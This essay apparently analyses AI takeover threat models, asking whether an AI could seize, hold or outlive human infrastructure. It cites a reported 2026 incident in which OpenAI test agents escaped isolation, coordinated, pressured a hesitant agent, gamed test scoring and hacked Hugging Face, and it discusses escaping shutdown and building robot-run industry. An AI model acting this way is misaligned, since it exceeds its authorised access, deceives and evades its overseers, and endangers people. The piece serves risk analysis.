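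Skill at breaking into computers narrows the gap in tools, and it would be more useful to an AI than to a human hacker. An AI can store its information on a computer it has taken over and, if the computer is powerful enough, run another copy of itself there. However, AISI had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI says it can't tell whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

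### The agents that left their test

In July 2026, AI agents broke into real systems that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but agents got online, messaged each other, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

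OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 had taken part in the attack.

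*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that, within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any of the test's tasks to raise their scores. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept answers obtained this way. They had concluded from a published description of the test that the program would check how they got each answer, and none of them corrected this belief. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did nothing for their scores.

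The agents cooperated, as Karnofsky assumed copies would. Some looked for weaknesses while others looked for passwords or coordinated the work, and some gave up on their own tasks to gather access that might help the group. LeCun's critics predicted something like this when they said an AI with an ordinary goal could seek power without wanting to dominate. But the agents also got in each other's way, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. When another stopped because it doubted whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, a fellow agent posted "GO" and set it a six-minute deadline.

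People had several chances to stop the agents earlier. An OpenAI team noticed some agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related failure in July didn't know how important this was. They rebuilt the affected system, which incidentally deleted the agents' messages, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Since these agents made little effort to be subtle, this is a reason to doubt that people would notice a takeover attempt promptly.

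The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far that AI agents can reach valuable tools without permission. For several days the agents could use other companies' computers, and they shared what they found there with hundreds of other agents. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It might be the last one we get, according to one of the outside investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

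The Hugging Face incident is much weaker evidence that AI agents could keep such tools than that they could reach them. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the agents were trying to pass a test rather than to keep control of systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards it uses for customers would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but this is the company's own judgement. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, although the first messages between agents date from May.

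The agents also lost their access to Hugging Face once people there started looking. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI contacted the company to have the stolen passwords cancelled, it learned that they no longer worked. No AI system is known to have kept control of anything that people were determined to take back.

The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. That wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download and run. In July, AISI estimated that the best downloadable model was four to seven months behind the leading private models at hacking. The gap was six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If the current gap holds, agents about as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face could soon be running on machines that no AI company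 can switch off.

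## Would an AI need an industrial base of its own?

An AI on a machine that no company can switch off would still need electricity from power stations that people run. It would be in much the same position as the Bronze Age soldier whose tank ran out of fuel within a day. How serious this is depends on whether the AI is trying to disrupt human society, control it while people carry on working, or outlive it.

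An AI could cause disruption without any industry of its own. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that fairly ordinary improvements in drones, robots, and cyber and biological weapons would be enough to kill huge numbers of people, so stories of AI takeover don't need "magical" technologies. It argues that the main danger is AI strategists that use many such weapons together to seize power. But an AI could wreck a society without gaining control of it. If it brought down the power grid, for example, it might switch itself off and leave the surviving humans in charge.

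To control a society, an AI would need people to keep running the power stations and factories. Human rulers depend on other people in the same way. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that secretly takes over one country and rules it through human puppets. This arrangement is vulnerable because workers who find out can stop working.

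| Outcome | Who does the physical work | What the AI needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Existing weapons and machines | Access | Good defences |
| Control | People | Access, and enough people who obey | Workers who refuse, or a shutdown |
| Outliving humanity | Machines | Mines, factories and power that run without people | One essential part that it can't make |

Only an AI that meant to outlive humanity would need a complete industrial base that ran without people. Sceptics say that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, because nobody would be left to run the grid or make chips. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses this objection in *Foom & Doom 1*. One answer is that an AI could gain power first and let people build chips and robots for a few decades before it killed them. But Byrnes thinks AI systems could kill everyone after very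 little preparation and rebuild from what was left.

### What keeps a data centre running

*The AI industrial explosion*, by Damon Binder of the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), puts the power use of a server with eight AI chips at about 12 kilowatts and its cost at about $275,000. The building, cooling, power equipment and network bring the total to about $425,000 per server. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore hold about 8,300 servers and cost about $3.5 billion.

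We can only guess how many minds the data centre could run. Binder uses Carlsmith's central estimate that 10^15 calculations a second might match a human brain. One server does about 30 times that many. On that estimate, the data centre could run about 250,000 minds at human speed, but Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so the true number could be a hundred times lower or higher.

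When the grid fails, batteries typically keep a data centre running for a few minutes while diesel generators start. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a good generator turns about 40 per cent of it into electricity. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts would therefore need about 25,000 litres an hour, so a road tanker would have to arrive roughly every hour and a half.

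Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. Pumps and fans have to carry that heat away, often with help from a steady supply of water. If the cooling stops, the chips slow down and then shut off to prevent damage, usually within minutes. Technicians also have to replace the servers, cables, pumps and power supplies that break.

Replacement parts for AI hardware come from all over the world. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, which gets its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about a millimetre. Much of the skill needed to make them is spread among many employees who each know different tricks, and some may not realise how much they know. An AI that broke into Zeiss's computers therefore probably wouldn't find complete instructions for making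 the mirrors.

### What would fail first

If everybody stopped work tomorrow, the grid would probably fail first. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and supply has to match demand every second. Automatic systems do much of the balancing, but they can't clear a blocked coal conveyor or mend a fallen line. Most grids would probably fail within hours or days, though some hydroelectric dams might supply a small area for much longer. Backup generators would then use up the diesel on site, which is often enough for a day or two.

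The chips would last much longer. Even if one server in ten failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years.

The parts of a data centre that would fail soonest are also the easiest to replace. Solar panels can work for decades, and an AI that had prepared could disconnect them from the grid and add batteries. If panels average a fifth of their maximum output, running all 8,300 servers would take about 500 megawatts of panels. The AI could instead switch off 99% of the servers and keep them as spares. The remaining 83 would need only about five megawatts of panels and, on the central estimate, could run about 2,500 minds.

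That might give the AI decades to rebuild the chip industry. It also wouldn't need to copy today's factories, which have to make chips cheaply. For example, electron beams can draw very fine patterns without ASML's most complicated machines. They are far too slow for most manufacturers, but an AI with no competitors might not need the speed.

Whether an AI would need its own industrial base depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will eventually run on something like one gaming graphics card, in which case the world may already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies. He expects this from a new kind of AI that learns more like a brain, rather than from bigger language models. If he is wrong and a capable AI needs thousands of servers working together, it would have far fewer spare chips.

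In either case, the AI would need robots to clean the panels, change the parts and repair each other. One fire or flood could destroy a small group of robots, or the robots could wear out before they had built replacements. An AI that did not need to act soon would be safer if it let people finish the factories first.

### What robots can do now

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots the world made last year and how quickly production was growing. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI.

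| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Production doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most humanoid robots can't yet do much useful work, and buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. So their fast growth is a poor guide to what would happen if companies wanted them as workers.

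The software that controls robots is improving. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, writes that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models can fly drones and program robot dogs. These tasks are much easier than repairing a power station, but he argues that the machinery isn't the main obstacle. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. An AI that could do any remote job a person can do should be able to control such machines too.

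That is a good argument about control, but it applies less to upkeep. A surgeon who operates through a robot has technicians nearby and a manufacturer that supplies new parts. A self-sufficient AI would need robots that could do the work of both the technicians and the manufacturer.

Denain and Rivière also work out which parts would run short if demand for robots suddenly rose. The tightest limit is on reducers, precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs six reducers of one type and four of another, and manufacturers make about 3 million of the first and 2 million of the second a year. Either supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody used these gears for anything else.

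New factories also take time to build. Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but similar projects outside China usually take two years or more. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Denain and Rivière think that if robots became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, producers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so replacing most of them would take much longer. The forecast assumes that ordinary people run the factories and mostly leaves out robots that help to build robots, so it may underestimate the pace of production in a world with superintelligence. It also assumes that everyone involved wants the robots built, which would not be true in a war between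 humans and an AI.

### Machines that build machines

Robots that build robots could grow in number much faster than today's economy grows. Suppose that producing $1 of goods a year takes *k* dollars of machinery, uses up *a* dollars of materials, and wears out a fraction *d* of the machinery each year. If all the rest of the output becomes new machinery, production grows at the rate

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*

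and doubles every 0.69/*g* years. With *k* = 0.6, *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05, for example, *g* is 0.78 and production doubles in less than eleven months.

Those numbers are invented, but they give a result close to Binder's.

Binder solves the same kind of problem for 398 industries at once, using 2017 US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. When robots and computers replace all the workers, he gets a growth rate of 0.79 a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, output still doubles in just over two years. Today's economy can't grow this fast because a new factory is useless without new workers, and people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

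The first doubling would be slower, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects it to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion*, a reader objects that chip production could limit the whole expansion. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment needed, so producers could start early and build more capacity, though he hasn't studied this in detail. But an industry that accounts for little spending isn't necessarily easy to expand. ASML's best machines don't work without Zeiss's mirrors, which are a tiny part of the world economy. A forum user who reposted the podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) thinks Binder shows that rapid growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

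Binder is also describing a boom that happens in the open, with investors competing to fund it, but an AI hiding from people would have to start with whatever it could build unnoticed. If that were a thousandth of the base it needed, getting there would take ten doublings, or about ten years at one a year. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* guesses that building the robots and factories might take only about a year, but says the AI would be most vulnerable to attack during that time.

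### Can thinking replace experiments?

A superintelligence might shorten all this by inventing better technology. *Thinkism*, an essay by Wired's founding executive editor, Kevin Kelly, criticises a scenario in which an AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories, and has nanotechnology within days. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading published research, and that experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells' own processes. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) adds that a simulation is faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, so someone still has to check it against reality.

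Protein folding has since provided evidence for both sides. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and far faster. But it had learned from more than 100,000 shapes that scientists had worked out by experiment over half a century.

Kelly is right that faster thinking can't remove the wait for experiments, but he doesn't show how many rounds of experiments a much better mind would need. Suppose an invention takes 50 rounds of work, each with two weeks of thinking and two weeks of experiments, or almost four years in total. An AI that thinks instantly would still need almost two years, because it can't hurry the experiments. If it also chose experiments so well that it needed only ten rounds, it would finish in 20 weeks.

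*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the time needed to develop a decisive technology as an objection it has to answer. Yudkowsky's imagined AI orders its proteins from existing laboratories, so it doesn't have to build a factory before it can start. It would still need a person or measuring equipment to find out whether the proteins worked.

Curing ageing may also be much harder than anything a takeover requires. The economy Binder describes uses no new science, and *Stuxnet, not Skynet* relies on familiar kinds of weapons. Slow experiments would protect people from new technologies for a while, but not from an AI that could win with existing ones.

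The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They say this gives companies and governments many chances to intervene, even if AI systems start improving themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the effects may be gradual only at first. The Hugging Face break-in also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible. Their argument is stronger when applied to an AI trying to outlive humanity, because that would take a great deal of visible construction.

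### Learning without practice

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that an AI shut in a data centre couldn't become superintelligent at most things, because it would have no way to practise them. Programming is an exception, since the internet is full of actual programs. For most other jobs there are only descriptions and advice, which is like trying to learn chess from the commentary without seeing the games. Even an AI that learned more from each example would have no examples of these jobs to learn from.

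Reed also doesn't think an AI could simulate the practice it needs. He argues that it couldn't tell whether it was really improving, and that many results depend on what other people want, which they reveal only by acting. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. The plans he spends weeks making are useless within about five minutes.

Byrnes would answer that intelligence is the ability to cope with situations like this. Human brains evolved on the African savannah, yet people invented computers and rockets without any change in the brain's design. Someone who has never used a remote-controlled robot can learn to operate one in a few hours. Byrnes expects a future AI to learn any new task in the same way, and thinks it could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years or less.

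Reed replies to this kind of argument that evolution had a huge variety of real problems on which to test its designs, and researchers in an isolated data centre wouldn't. This is a reason to expect slower progress, but not a decisive one, because games, mathematics and programming might provide enough variety. Byrnes's example of a million fast copies that master cryptocurrency in a day is also a favourable one, because they could learn it from documents and code, but couldn't learn to polish Zeiss's mirrors that way.

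Reed calls AI systems' need for real-world practice great news. It would give people more warning, but the systems would get that practice by working in thousands of companies, and they would probably already be running some factories by the time they had learned how.

### Handing over control because it pays

People might build the industrial base themselves and let AI systems run it, without any conflict. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. It would save $720 a day and pay for itself in six weeks. A company that refused to buy one would soon have higher costs than its rivals.

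Countries would face the same pressure. If production doubles every year, a country that starts two years before a rival has four times the rival's output, including weapons. Binder thinks that even if the United States and China agreed to stop, some other country would go ahead. This may be too pessimistic, since governments did agree to phase out CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. But substitutes for CFCs were available, and no country could have outproduced everyone else by continuing to use CFCs.

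A company that hands work to an AI keeps control as long as it can tell what the AI is doing and can manage without it. Companies could lose that control gradually, by letting an AI order supplies, then choose suppliers, then decide what to build. Each step might save money, but going back would mean finding people who still knew how to do the job.

Workers would have some power as long as the machines needed them. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Those workers could also halt production by refusing to work. But this power would give their employers a strong reason to automate the remaining tasks.

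Binder worries about what human rulers would do with such an economy. Governments have needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep governments accountable. A ruler with automated factories and weapons could ignore the public, as some rulers with oil wealth already do. A person rather than an AI would then be in control, at least while the machines obeyed. A voluntary handover would become an AI takeover only if people wanted control back and the AI systems could refuse.

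### What to look for

Reed's view would gain support if companies had to keep training models separately for each new kind of work, and if models that did well on tests kept failing in real jobs. Kelly's would gain support if laboratories using the best AI still needed about as many rounds of experiments as before. Byrnes's would look much stronger if one model could learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in a few hours, as a person can, or if developing each new drug or material took far fewer experiments.

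Evidence that an AI could become self-sufficient would include companies buying humanoid robots for ordinary work, and robots doing most of the work in the factories that make them. Rapid growth in the production of reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, would suggest that parts weren't much of an obstacle. Chips probably would be an obstacle if new chip factories still took years to build however much anyone spent.

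Engineers could also test self-sufficiency by keeping people out of a data centre and seeing how long robots could keep it running. They could begin with a full store of spare parts, then require other robots to make the parts, and later the materials as well. At each stage they could count the hours of human work needed for each hour of computing, including the work of miners and lorry drivers. As long as that number stayed well above zero, an AI that killed everyone would risk its own survival.
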